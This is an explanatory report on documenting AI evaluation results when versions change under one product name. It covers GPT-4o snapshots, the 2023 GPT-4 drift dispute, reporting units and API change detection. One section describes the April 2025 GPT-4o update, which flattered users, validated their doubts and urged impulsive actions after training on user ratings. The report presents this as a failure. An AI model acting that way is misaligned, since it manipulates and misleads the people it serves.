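# Reporting AI evaluation results when model versions change often

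## What an evaluation result describes

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, for instance when a user asks it for something harmful. Developers, government institutes, corporate buyers and academic researchers all run evaluations, and they usually publish the results under a product name such as GPT-4o or Claude. Developers often keep the name while they retrain, patch and replace the model behind it, and they do this faster than anyone can repeat the tests. Someone who reads the score a few months later has to work out whether it describes a line of related models, one model version from a specific date, the service now on sale, or everything the company was running at the time of the test.

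Authors often give too little detail for readers to identify the system tested. Among medical studies that named a model family, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the share giving enough detail was 38.4% in 2023 and 73.5% in 2026. The criterion was lenient, since an access date could be enough, yet half of the randomised evidence in the survey could not be traced to a definite version.

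### From training run to product

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, the developer uses example answers, human ratings and practice tasks to adjust the weights so that the model follows instructions but declines some. A *version* is one fixed set of trained weights, released or not. A *checkpoint* is one of the many versions the developer saves during training. Testers often have to evaluate a checkpoint because the released version does not exist yet.

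One pre-training run can yield many versions, since a developer can post-train the same starting weights repeatedly. A *model family* is a group of models that share a name or a large pre-training run. These two criteria can group models differently. European Union law also has its own definition of "model".

A *snapshot* is a released version that is meant not to change and has a dated or numbered name. An *alias* is a name that points to whichever version the provider currently serves. For example, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the alias chat-latest in May 2026 and moved it to a newer model in June, August and October.

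Users interact with a *deployed configuration*, which consists of a model version and the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's words), safeguards, tools, reasoning budget and serving software used with it. Evaluators use their own software, the *harness*, to present the test tasks to the model and manage its tools and memory.

### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI issued three snapshots of GPT-4o in 2024, dated May 13, August 6 and November 20. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page for developers describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model" and lists all three, but doesn't explain what changed between them. The bare name gpt-4o is an alias that the page lists as pointing to the August snapshot, so a developer who asks for GPT-4o gets neither the first version nor the latest. It is harder to find out when the alias moved. When someone asked about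 this in *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply offered a home-made list of aliases and their current targets, with no dates of change.

The snapshots score differently. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, has a separate row for each. The research organisation Epoch AI also lists them separately, as *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*. In the table below, MMLU is a broad exam across academic subjects, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, MATH is a set of competition problems and SimpleQA is a test of short factual answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number.

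| Snapshot | MMLU (OpenAI) | GPQA (OpenAI) | MATH (OpenAI) | SimpleQA (OpenAI) | MATH Level 5 (Epoch AI) | ECI (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 87.2 | 49.9 | 76.6 | 39.0 | 51 | 128 |
| August 6 | 88.7 | 53.1 | 75.9 | 40.1 | 53 | 127 |
| November 20 | 85.7 | 46.0 | 68.5 | 38.8 | 50 | 129 |

In OpenAI's own results, the November snapshot of GPT-4o scores about eight points lower than the May snapshot on MATH and about seven points lower than the August snapshot on GPQA. SimpleQA scores barely differ. But on Epoch AI's index, the November snapshot scores highest of the three. The two organisations used different question sets and harnesses, so neither result refutes the other. OpenAI's table also has no error margins, which would help in judging the smaller gaps. Anyone who writes "GPT-4o scores 53% on GPQA" has chosen one of three available scores. There is arguably a fourth,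 because OpenAI lists the smaller GPT-4o mini under the same heading, with a GPQA score of 40.2.

### Four objects behind one score

The *object tested* is whatever answered the questions. For the rows above, that was a named snapshot, accessed through OpenAI's API, with the system message "You are a helpful assistant." and no worked examples in the prompt. The *object reported on* is whatever the author names in the claim, often just "GPT-4o".

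The model users can reach depends on the channel as well as the date. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 but leave the API unchanged, so programmers could still call the model after ChatGPT subscribers could no longer select it.

The *object a release decision concerns* is broader than any of these. When a company decides to launch a model, it is deciding about months of future use, under safeguards that it may later change and that some users will try to get around. Nobody can test all of that in advance, so the decision-makers have to generalize from the object tested to something larger, and the quality of their decision depends partly on how well they do this.

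Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that when a developer tests "the model" and a customer uses "the model", it is easy to take the shared word as evidence that the two are the same thing. He argues that neither a product name nor a version family establishes continuity, since models with shared training can still behave differently. In his example, a law firm considering an AI research tool would be authorising a particular model build together with a database index, retrieval settings, a system prompt, a drafting template, a citation checker and a review instruction for its lawyers. A legal-reasoning score for the underlying model covers only one of these components.

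### Four candidate reporting units

A *reporting unit* is the object or period that a published result claims to describe. Publishers have four main candidates.

Results for a model family are useful because people buy, discuss and regulate AI under family names. They also stay useful for longer, and if the members share a pre-training run, evidence about one is some evidence about the others. But a single figure for the family hides the spread shown in the GPT-4o table. Where a family begins and ends is also partly a matter of convention. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of published evaluations, counted Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 separately where each had its own launch materials, but counted the three sizes of Llama 3 that Meta launched together as one release.

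A model version is the narrowest unit a result can describe and the easiest to check. Its weights are fixed, so a second evaluator with access can repeat the test and see whether the result holds. But developers release new versions faster than evaluators can test them, and even a sound result may describe weights that customers can no longer use.

The deployed configuration is the most important unit to report for anyone who cares about real-world effects, because benefits and harms come from the running service, not the stored weights. It is also the least stable unit, and outsiders can see little of it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, for example, tell ChatGPT users that the company will keep adjusting its models' thinking time. Each adjustment gives users a slightly different system under the same name.

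A company can also report on a period, covering everything it ran between two dates, including versions it never sold. This is the only unit of reporting that covers risks from models used inside the company, and reports are due on fixed dates even if nothing has launched. However, outside readers may be unable to tell which model a finding applies to, and a change made just after one report may go unreported for months.

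### Capability results and safety results

A model's ability to produce correct instructions for culturing a dangerous pathogen depends mostly on the weights learned in training. Whether the deployed service gives those instructions to a stranger also depends on safeguards, some of which sit outside the weights. For example, a provider can change the refusal rate without changing the weights by switching on a content classifier, a separate program that blocks certain outputs. Earlier refusal results would then be out of date, although earlier measurements of the model's capability would still hold. Evaluators can therefore reasonably report capability results by model version, but they need to report refusal results with the deployed configuration and a date.

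The distinction matters for the *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a release to report capability and safety tests (some developers call it a model card). In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. They ask developers to name the versions tested, mark any that is identical to the deployed version, and list the safeguards active in each test. They write that developers should ideally test both with and without safeguards. Testing without them approximates the capabilities available to an attacker who bypasses them, and testing with them measures how they affect safety and usefulness.

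A model's weights and its surroundings cannot always be separated cleanly, because some safeguards are applied through training. A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse, or try to make it unlearn hazardous knowledge, and either step produces a new version. Removing safeguards also does not always reveal more ability. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests in which OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its mitigations than without them, perhaps because training a model never to refuse had damaged it slightly.

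Capability also depends on settings. In OpenAI's results, the reasoning model o3-mini scores 67.6 on GPQA at its low reasoning level, 74.9 at the default and 77.2 at the high level. That spread is wider than the gap between any two GPT-4o snapshots on the same test. The evaluator therefore has to report the settings as well as the version name.

### The versioning problem

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how changing model versions affect research and calls this the versioning problem. A scientist who publishes a finding about a model assumes that the model is stable, so that its past outputs are informative about whatever later carries the same label. With a closed model, which users can reach only through the provider's interface, the scientist cannot check that assumption.

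Michaelov and colleagues conclude that findings reliably apply only to the specific runs of the specific instances tested. They note that several versions of a model can share a name, the default version can change, and providers have not always announced updates. A new version may differ substantially from the old one, because even additional training on similar data can abruptly change a model's internal workings and performance. Memory of a user's past chats and the software around the model can also change its behaviour. Even if the provider froze all of this, it would eventually retire the model, and nobody could then replicate the finding. Even if it never retired the model, differences in hardware, software and numerical precision would still affect outputs, and providers rarely disclose them.

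That conclusion is strict, and they allow exceptions to it. A single success proves that some system could do the task once, and a study of how people respond to a popular product has good reason to use that product. The conclusion is also about what a reader may assume. How far versions actually drift has to be measured, and the GPT-4o scores suggest that the drift ranges from almost nothing on one test to eight points on another.

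Michaelov and colleagues say providers could do three things about it: let users specify the exact version, keep old versions available long enough for most comparisons, and give assurances that users can trust both promises. They know of no provider that offers these features and assurances. OpenAI's snapshots meet much of the first condition. As for keeping old versions available, OpenAI gave notice on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down the August and November snapshots of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, although the company's stated minimum for generally available models is six. It says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for longer. Customers also have to take the provider's word that a dated name refers to the same model over time, because they cannot inspect the weights. In the meantime, researchers can report the approximate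 version and the date of the run, which mainly helps readers see when they should definitely *not* expect the same behaviour.

Open weights remove much of the difficulty. If a developer publishes the weights and the code to run them, anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy and test the same version years later. The publisher can still replace or withdraw the files, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and, where possible, to store a copy. They also ask for the code and the details of the set-up, because hardware and software still matter. But testing the weights alone reveals little about the filters, prompts and tools in a product built on them.

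### Four questions for any reporting practice

Whoever publishes evaluation results for a changing model has to answer four questions, openly or by default.

1. **What is the reporting unit?** Reynolds offers a way to make the answer checkable. A result should state the object evaluated, the population of cases it faced, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period to which the claim applies.

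2. **What triggers a new report?** It may be a launch, a date in the calendar or a *material change*, one large enough to alter a reader's or regulator's conclusion and so to require new evidence. Reynolds wants developers to state which product changes invalidate a result. OpenAI did something close to this on September 25, 2026, when it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images: OpenAI advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations, though neither model had changed its name.

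3. **What evidence carries over?** *Carry-over* is the use of results from one version as evidence about another that nobody tested. Under the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, a developer that tested only earlier or alternative versions must estimate how far their capability differs from that of the deployed one to earn full marks. A brief description in words will do, since no established method exists.

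4. **How do results link over time?** One method is a *bridge run*, in which an evaluator tests the old and new version, or uses the old and new test, side by side. Another is *restatement*, the recomputing of earlier published results under a new method so that the series stays comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, asks which choices of dataset, prompt, scoring, temperature and access make a comparison between versions fair, and what would falsify any trend that the report claims.

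## GPT-4 in March and June 2023: two versions under one name

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and put a different version behind the same name three months later. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), dated June 13, introduced the snapshot gpt-4-0613 and set a retirement date for its predecessor, gpt-4-0314. Developers who requested gpt-4 without a version suffix would move to the new snapshot automatically on June 27. The announcement listed gpt-4 among the "stable model names", although the model behind that name was about to change.

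By July 2023, many regular users believed that GPT-4 had got worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) describes a widely viewed claim that OpenAI had degraded the model to save computing costs, which the company denied. That month, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published measurements that seemed to prove the users right.

### The comparison

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. They used OpenAI's API, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to a low 0.1. The first edition covered four tasks: prime numbers, sensitive questions, programming and visual puzzles. Later editions covered eight. These are the later results for GPT-4 on seven of them:

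| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers (500 questions) | Exact counts | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions (1,506) | Direct answers | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems (50) | Code that passes as submitted | 52.0% | 10.0% |
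| Questions that need several Wikipedia look-ups | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On the eighth task, visual puzzles, GPT-4 gained about two points. GPT-3.5's scores often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4's. On primes, for example, GPT-3.5's score rose from 49.6% to 76.2% while GPT-4's fell.

Small changes in a score could hide larger changes in the answers. GPT-4 lost about four points on the medical exam, but 12.2% of its answers differed between the two versions, because the June version corrected some errors and made new ones. Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the change might be chance. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's poll answers changed. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, and 7.0% of the June version's. *A Calibrated Instrument for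 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a paper on measuring such changes, describes these repeat runs as the closest published counterpart to its own check for false alarms.

### A test made only of primes

In the first edition, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy was 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June. In the revised edition, the figures were 84.0% and 51.1%. The figures changed because the revised edition used different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed that every number in the original test was prime, so the right answer was always yes.

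Suppose a program answers "prime" 97.6% of the time without doing any arithmetic. On 500 primes, it gets 488 right. After an update, it answers "prime" only 2.4% of the time and gets 12 right. Its score falls by 95 points, even though it had no skill before or after the update. If the test also included 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the program would score 50% both times.

| | Correct on 500 primes | Correct on 500 composites | Score on primes only | Score on all 1,000 |
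|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program before the update | 488 | 12 | 97.6% | 50.0% |
| Program after the update | 12 | 488 | 2.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, March | 488 | 352 | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 12 | 499 | 2.4% | 51.1% |

GPT-4's June version behaved almost exactly like the updated program and called about 99% of the numbers composite. The March version's results are harder to interpret. The totals in the two editions imply that it identified 352 composites correctly, or 70%, far more than a program that nearly always answers "prime" would. But when Narayanan and Kapoor ran their own test on 500 composites, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and that all four models were equally bad.

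The two teams had chosen different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4's score is therefore no evidence that it could do more than apply this shortcut, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on it.

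The revised edition did document a real change. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step before answering. GPT-4's responses averaged 638 characters in March but four characters in June, because the model had stopped writing out its steps. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, while the June version scored 51% with or without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but doubted that GPT-4 had ever calculated anything in its steps, since it tended to list the divisors to try and then say that none worked. The responses that Chen and colleagues printed give mixed evidence on this. For 2647, GPT-4 worked through every prime up to 47 and got one quotient slightly wrong. For 4323, it divided by 3, got 1441, wrongly reported a remainder and concluded that the number was prime.

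The happy-number task is better evidence that the steps mattered. (A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits.) The March version scored 83.6% with the step-by-step instruction and 27.0% without it. It could not have scored 83.6% by giving the same answer every time. The June version scored 35.2% with the instruction, and it usually answered that a range contained one happy number, whatever the range.

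### Code that failed on formatting

For the programming task, Chen and colleagues took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and sent each of GPT-4's responses unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 26 responses from the March version and five from the June version.

The June version had begun to put a line of formatting marks before and after its code, probably to make it display properly in a chat window. The judge tried to run the marks as part of the program and rejected it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first edition had penalized the June version for adding helpful formatting, without checking whether its code was correct. In the revised edition, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again. The June version then passed 70% of the problems, while the March version still passed 52%. On this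 evidence, the June version was better at programming, though by a small margin of nine problems out of 50.

Chen and colleagues still counted the formatting as a fault, reasonably, since the prompt had asked for "the code only" and any software that ran GPT-4's output directly would have stopped working. Formatting also affected the Wikipedia task, but there it lowered the March score. The software that ran the searches required responses in a fixed layout, which the March version often didn't follow. In one case the March version found the right answer, but the software returned an error message. The rise from 1.2% to 37.8% is therefore at least partly because the June version's output fit the harness better.

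### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's main criticism was that readers had confused capability with behaviour. A model's capabilities are what it can do under some suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it does given a particular one. They argued that chatbots acquire capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while developers regularly adjust behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning, so we should expect behaviour to vary a lot between versions and capabilities to stay much the same. They inferred this rather than measuring it, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning can also suppress capabilities. But they were right that nothing in the first edition showed a loss of capability.

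Chen and colleagues cited the critique in their revision and fixed the two tests it had singled out. They also proposed that many of the changes occurred because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer. This large change in behaviour would break a program that looked for the exact text, but it is weak evidence about what the model could do.

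The revision did not establish whether the June version could still solve the mathematics problems with a different prompt. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without the step-by-step instruction, but they did not report searching for a new wording that would restore the missing steps. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of lost capability and said that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit it. Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

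The difference between behaviour and capability was decisive for someone assessing what GPT-4 could do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves pointed out that it mattered much less to a company whose product had stopped working. The company still had to find and test new prompts.

### What a date could and could not tell readers

After June 27, a result labelled "GPT-4" could have come from either version, because developers could still call the March snapshot by its dated name. A reader who assumed the wrong version would be off by about four percentage points on the medical exam and 75 points on the share of poll questions GPT-4 answered.

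A dated name removed that ambiguity, but developers couldn't tell from it what had changed. OpenAI had described gpt-4-0613 only as "an updated and improved model with function calling" (the ability to produce structured requests for other software to carry out). It didn't warn developers in the announcement that the model would skip its step-by-step reasoning, add marks around code or decline most opinion questions. On July 20, OpenAI added a note that most of its metrics had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", without naming any. It advised developers who needed consistency to use a dated snapshot, and extended support for the March version from September 2023 to at least June 2024.

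The software developer Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, doubted that GPT-4 had declined. He thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger problem, because nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

### How old the evidence is in research papers

The Harvard Data Science Review published the study in March 2024, nine months after OpenAI released the newer of the two versions (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*). Delays of this length are still common. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 empirical papers and reports published between July 18, 2025 and July 17, 2026. In the median paper or report, the newest model was 281 days old on the day of publication.

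The ages ranged from 11 to 939 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, but the newest models tested in three preprints posted on July 15, 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old. In 35 of the 40 records, at least one of the model families tested already had a publicly available successor. Only three records clearly included a rerun of any test on a newer model.

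Seven records identified a model precisely, by a dated snapshot or something equally specific. The share was much lower than in the medical survey described earlier, which used a looser criterion. Iacono often could not tell from names such as "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4o" which version had answered.

He chose the records for variety rather than at random, and coded them alone, so the counts describe only these 40 records. All 40 included an OpenAI model, for instance, which may partly reflect how he searched. For the whole field, he refers readers to *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of more than 18,000 records, which also found a substantial gap between the models tested and the best available.

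### Claims that expire at different speeds

Iacono separates the age of a model from what he calls claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion still has adequate support after models and products change. An old result remains evidence about the system that the researchers tested. The trouble starts when they write it in the present tense about "large language models". He proposes sorting claims into four types:

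| Type of claim | Examples | How quickly it may expire |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Accuracy, leaderboard position, "AI cannot do this" | Quickly, after a major new model or a change of harness |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | Refusals, tool use, speed, cost | Quickly, after a change to the product or its policies |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Types of mistake, effects of prompts | Variable, since a pattern can outlast a score |
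| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption | Often slowly, though the model still matters |

The GPT-4 dispute shows that this scheme can be hard to apply, because authors can only assign a claim to the right row if they already know what their test measured. Many readers took the first prime-number result as a claim about capability, but it turned out to be largely about behaviour.

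Iacono also drafted a "model-currency statement" in which authors would give the dates of the experiments, the exact models and settings, the type of claim, and any successor models or major changes since. They would also report whether they had rerun selected cases on a newer model, whether the conclusion had held, and when they would next review it. For the GPT-4 study, the statement would have listed gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, the API, the default system prompt and the temperature of 0.1, and classified the refusal results as claims about a deployed system.

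He completed the statement for his own paper, which he produced in two days with substantial help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT. He could not name the exact version because ChatGPT did not show it.

Iacono describes both the four-part classification and the reporting framework as unvalidated proposals. The classification doesn't specify when a claim expires, and the "half-lives" in his title are a metaphor, since he estimates no rate of decay. He doesn't know whether different reviewers would classify the same claim in the same way, which changes should prompt a new test, or whether a small rerun would predict the result of a full one. A small rerun's predictive value depends heavily on the choice of cases. A rerun of GPT-4 on a handful of primes in June 2023 would have agreed with the full test of 500 primes, and both would have been misleading about its skill.

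## Changes behind an unchanged name

Researchers could test the two GPT-4 versions of 2023 side by side because OpenAI kept both available under dated names. In April 2025, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT but not, at first, into its API. OpenAI withdrew that version within days because it flattered users, and ChatGPT users saw the same model name throughout.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

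Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the update in a post, saying it "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company shared no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify.

The fullest account of what went wrong is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. Sycophancy here meant more than compliments: the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Over six days, ChatGPT users who chose GPT-4o could get at least three different configurations:

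| Date in 2025 | What ChatGPT served as GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 to Friday, April 25 | The old or the new version, as the rollout proceeded |
| Friday, April 25 to Sunday, April 27 | The new version |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | The new version with a revised system prompt, meant to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 to Tuesday, April 29 | A mixture, during a rollback that took about 24 hours |
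| From late Tuesday, April 29 | The earlier version |

The sycophancy may have started before April 24. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes Altman blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so the version OpenAI restored may have been somewhat sycophantic too. OpenAI described that version only as more balanced.

The cause was in post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter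 post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### The checks that the update passed

OpenAI reviewed new ChatGPT models in four ways. It ran fixed test sets on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". In safety evaluations, OpenAI mainly tested whether the model might help malicious users, but also whether it gave bad answers on subjects such as suicide. Finally, in an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

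Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. It also had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' unease and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

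The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please raters would likely do well on it.

### Whether the system card still described ChatGPT

OpenAI said it described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". It had expected this update to be fairly subtle, so the main public safety document for the model was still OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated August 8, 2024. Between GPT-4o's launch and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, each with new post-training.

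Parts of the GPT-4o system card probably still applied to the updated model. For example, OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks after it solved 19% of high-school hacking challenges, none at college level and 1% of professional ones. If capability comes mainly from pre-training, an update to the model's personality was unlikely to change that rating. But this carries an old result over to a new version, and the only published support for doing so was that the two versions shared a name and pre-training.

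The persuasion rating was less secure. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o only "marginally" crossed from low to medium risk. The model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional human writing overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. A change in how the model talks to people could plausibly move a result that close to the threshold in either direction.

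The card treated the behaviour that caused the trouble as an open question. Early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and OpenAI wrote that it would study emotional reliance further. Eight months later, OpenAI still had no sycophancy test in its deployment process, and it acknowledged that it had not focused primarily on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The card could therefore give readers a fair idea of GPT-4o's hacking skills in the last week of April 2025, but not of how ChatGPT would respond to an angry or distressed user.

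The rollback restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which also differed from the system in the card because OpenAI had updated it since. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, records an update on March 27 that made GPT-4o "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". OpenAI put that version in the API under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest and promised a dated model in the following weeks.

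### OpenAI's promises and its later updates

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. It did not promise a new system card or published scores for each update.

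Since then, OpenAI has announced many small changes in its release notes, with varying promptness and detail. On June 6, 2025, it reported that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier, but the notes have no entry for the deployment. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on each answer at two settings, and unintentionally shortened it at a third, "Extended." It disclosed the error in a note dated February 4, the day it corrected the setting. Anyone who tested the model at that setting between those dates measured less than its usual performance.

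The company's notes on its February and March 2026 updates to the Instant models describe better tone and clearer answers but include no test results or known limitations. A June 2025 note on voice mode did list several limitations. Users now learn more often that a model has changed, but they still can't tell from most of these notes which earlier results no longer apply.

### Tracking probabilities from outside

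Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by repeating a benchmark at regular intervals, but this is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a method that costs far less because it examines only the probabilities a model assigns to possible first words of its response, rather than testing what the model can do.

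A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so even a one-token response can include five to 20 precise numbers. Almost any change to the weights should shift these numbers slightly, even when the prompt is unrelated to the purpose of the change.

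The numbers also fluctuate when nobody has changed the model, because providers process requests in batches and on different machines, which affects the rounding. The method therefore has to compare averages:

1. Every hour, send the single letter "x" to the *endpoint* (the address at which a provider serves a particular model) and request one token.
2. Record the log probabilities of the leading tokens. If a token that appears in other responses is missing from this one, give it the lowest value in this response.
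3. Average each token's log probability over 24 consecutive responses, and do the same for the next 24.
4. For each token, take the size of the difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the distance between the two windows.
5. Flag a change if the distance is above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

Suppose only two tokens appear, and their average log probabilities are −0.5 and −1.5 on one day and −0.7 and −1.2 on the next. The differences are 0.2 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.25, and the method flags nothing. At a distance of 1.0, the tokens' probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The second condition in step 5 prevents false alarms at endpoints that are always noisy.

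Chauvin and colleagues first tried the idea on five small open models, altering each in 58 ways by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. For these trials they used a permutation test, in which they mixed the responses from the original and altered models, split them at random into two groups many times, and counted how often a random split produced a larger distance than the real split. The table below compares the results with those of two existing approaches. Accuracy is the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost is for hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

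| Method | What it sends | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter, for a one-token answer | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of text | 25 prompts, for 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap, so it is uncertain whether the new method is more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it clearly costs less, by a factor of more than 2,000. It could also detect much smaller changes, in some cases a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

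### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They identified 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints from seven providers. On average, an endpoint had 0.86 suspected changes per year of observation.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability. This is partly because two companies that host open models, Chutes and Nebius, supplied more than half of the endpoints. But the rates also differed, with one change in 9.7 endpoint-years for OpenAI and xAI combined, which served their own models, and 36 in about 33 for the other eight providers. Publishing a model's weights doesn't oblige a hosting company to keep serving them in the same way. The host may compress the weights to save money, change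 its software or add a system prompt. When someone tests an open model through a host, the score is therefore a result for that host's configuration.

The data also give some support for dated names. OpenAI's August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o showed no detectable change between June and December 2025. Over the same months, the method flagged one change to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues had no record of what the providers did, so they could not calculate how many of their alarms were false or how many changes they missed. They set the thresholds high to avoid false alarms, which made small shifts easier to miss. When they asked providers about some of the earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers'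 conclusion that undisclosed changes are "pervasive" is plausible, but it depends on the suspected changes being real.

### A method that needs only the answers

Log-probability tracking works only where the provider returns the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. A provider can also obstruct the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

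Other methods examine the text itself. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, compared features such as vocabulary and emotional tone across thousands of generated reviews and news stories. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needed only a few one-token answers because they chose their prompts carefully.

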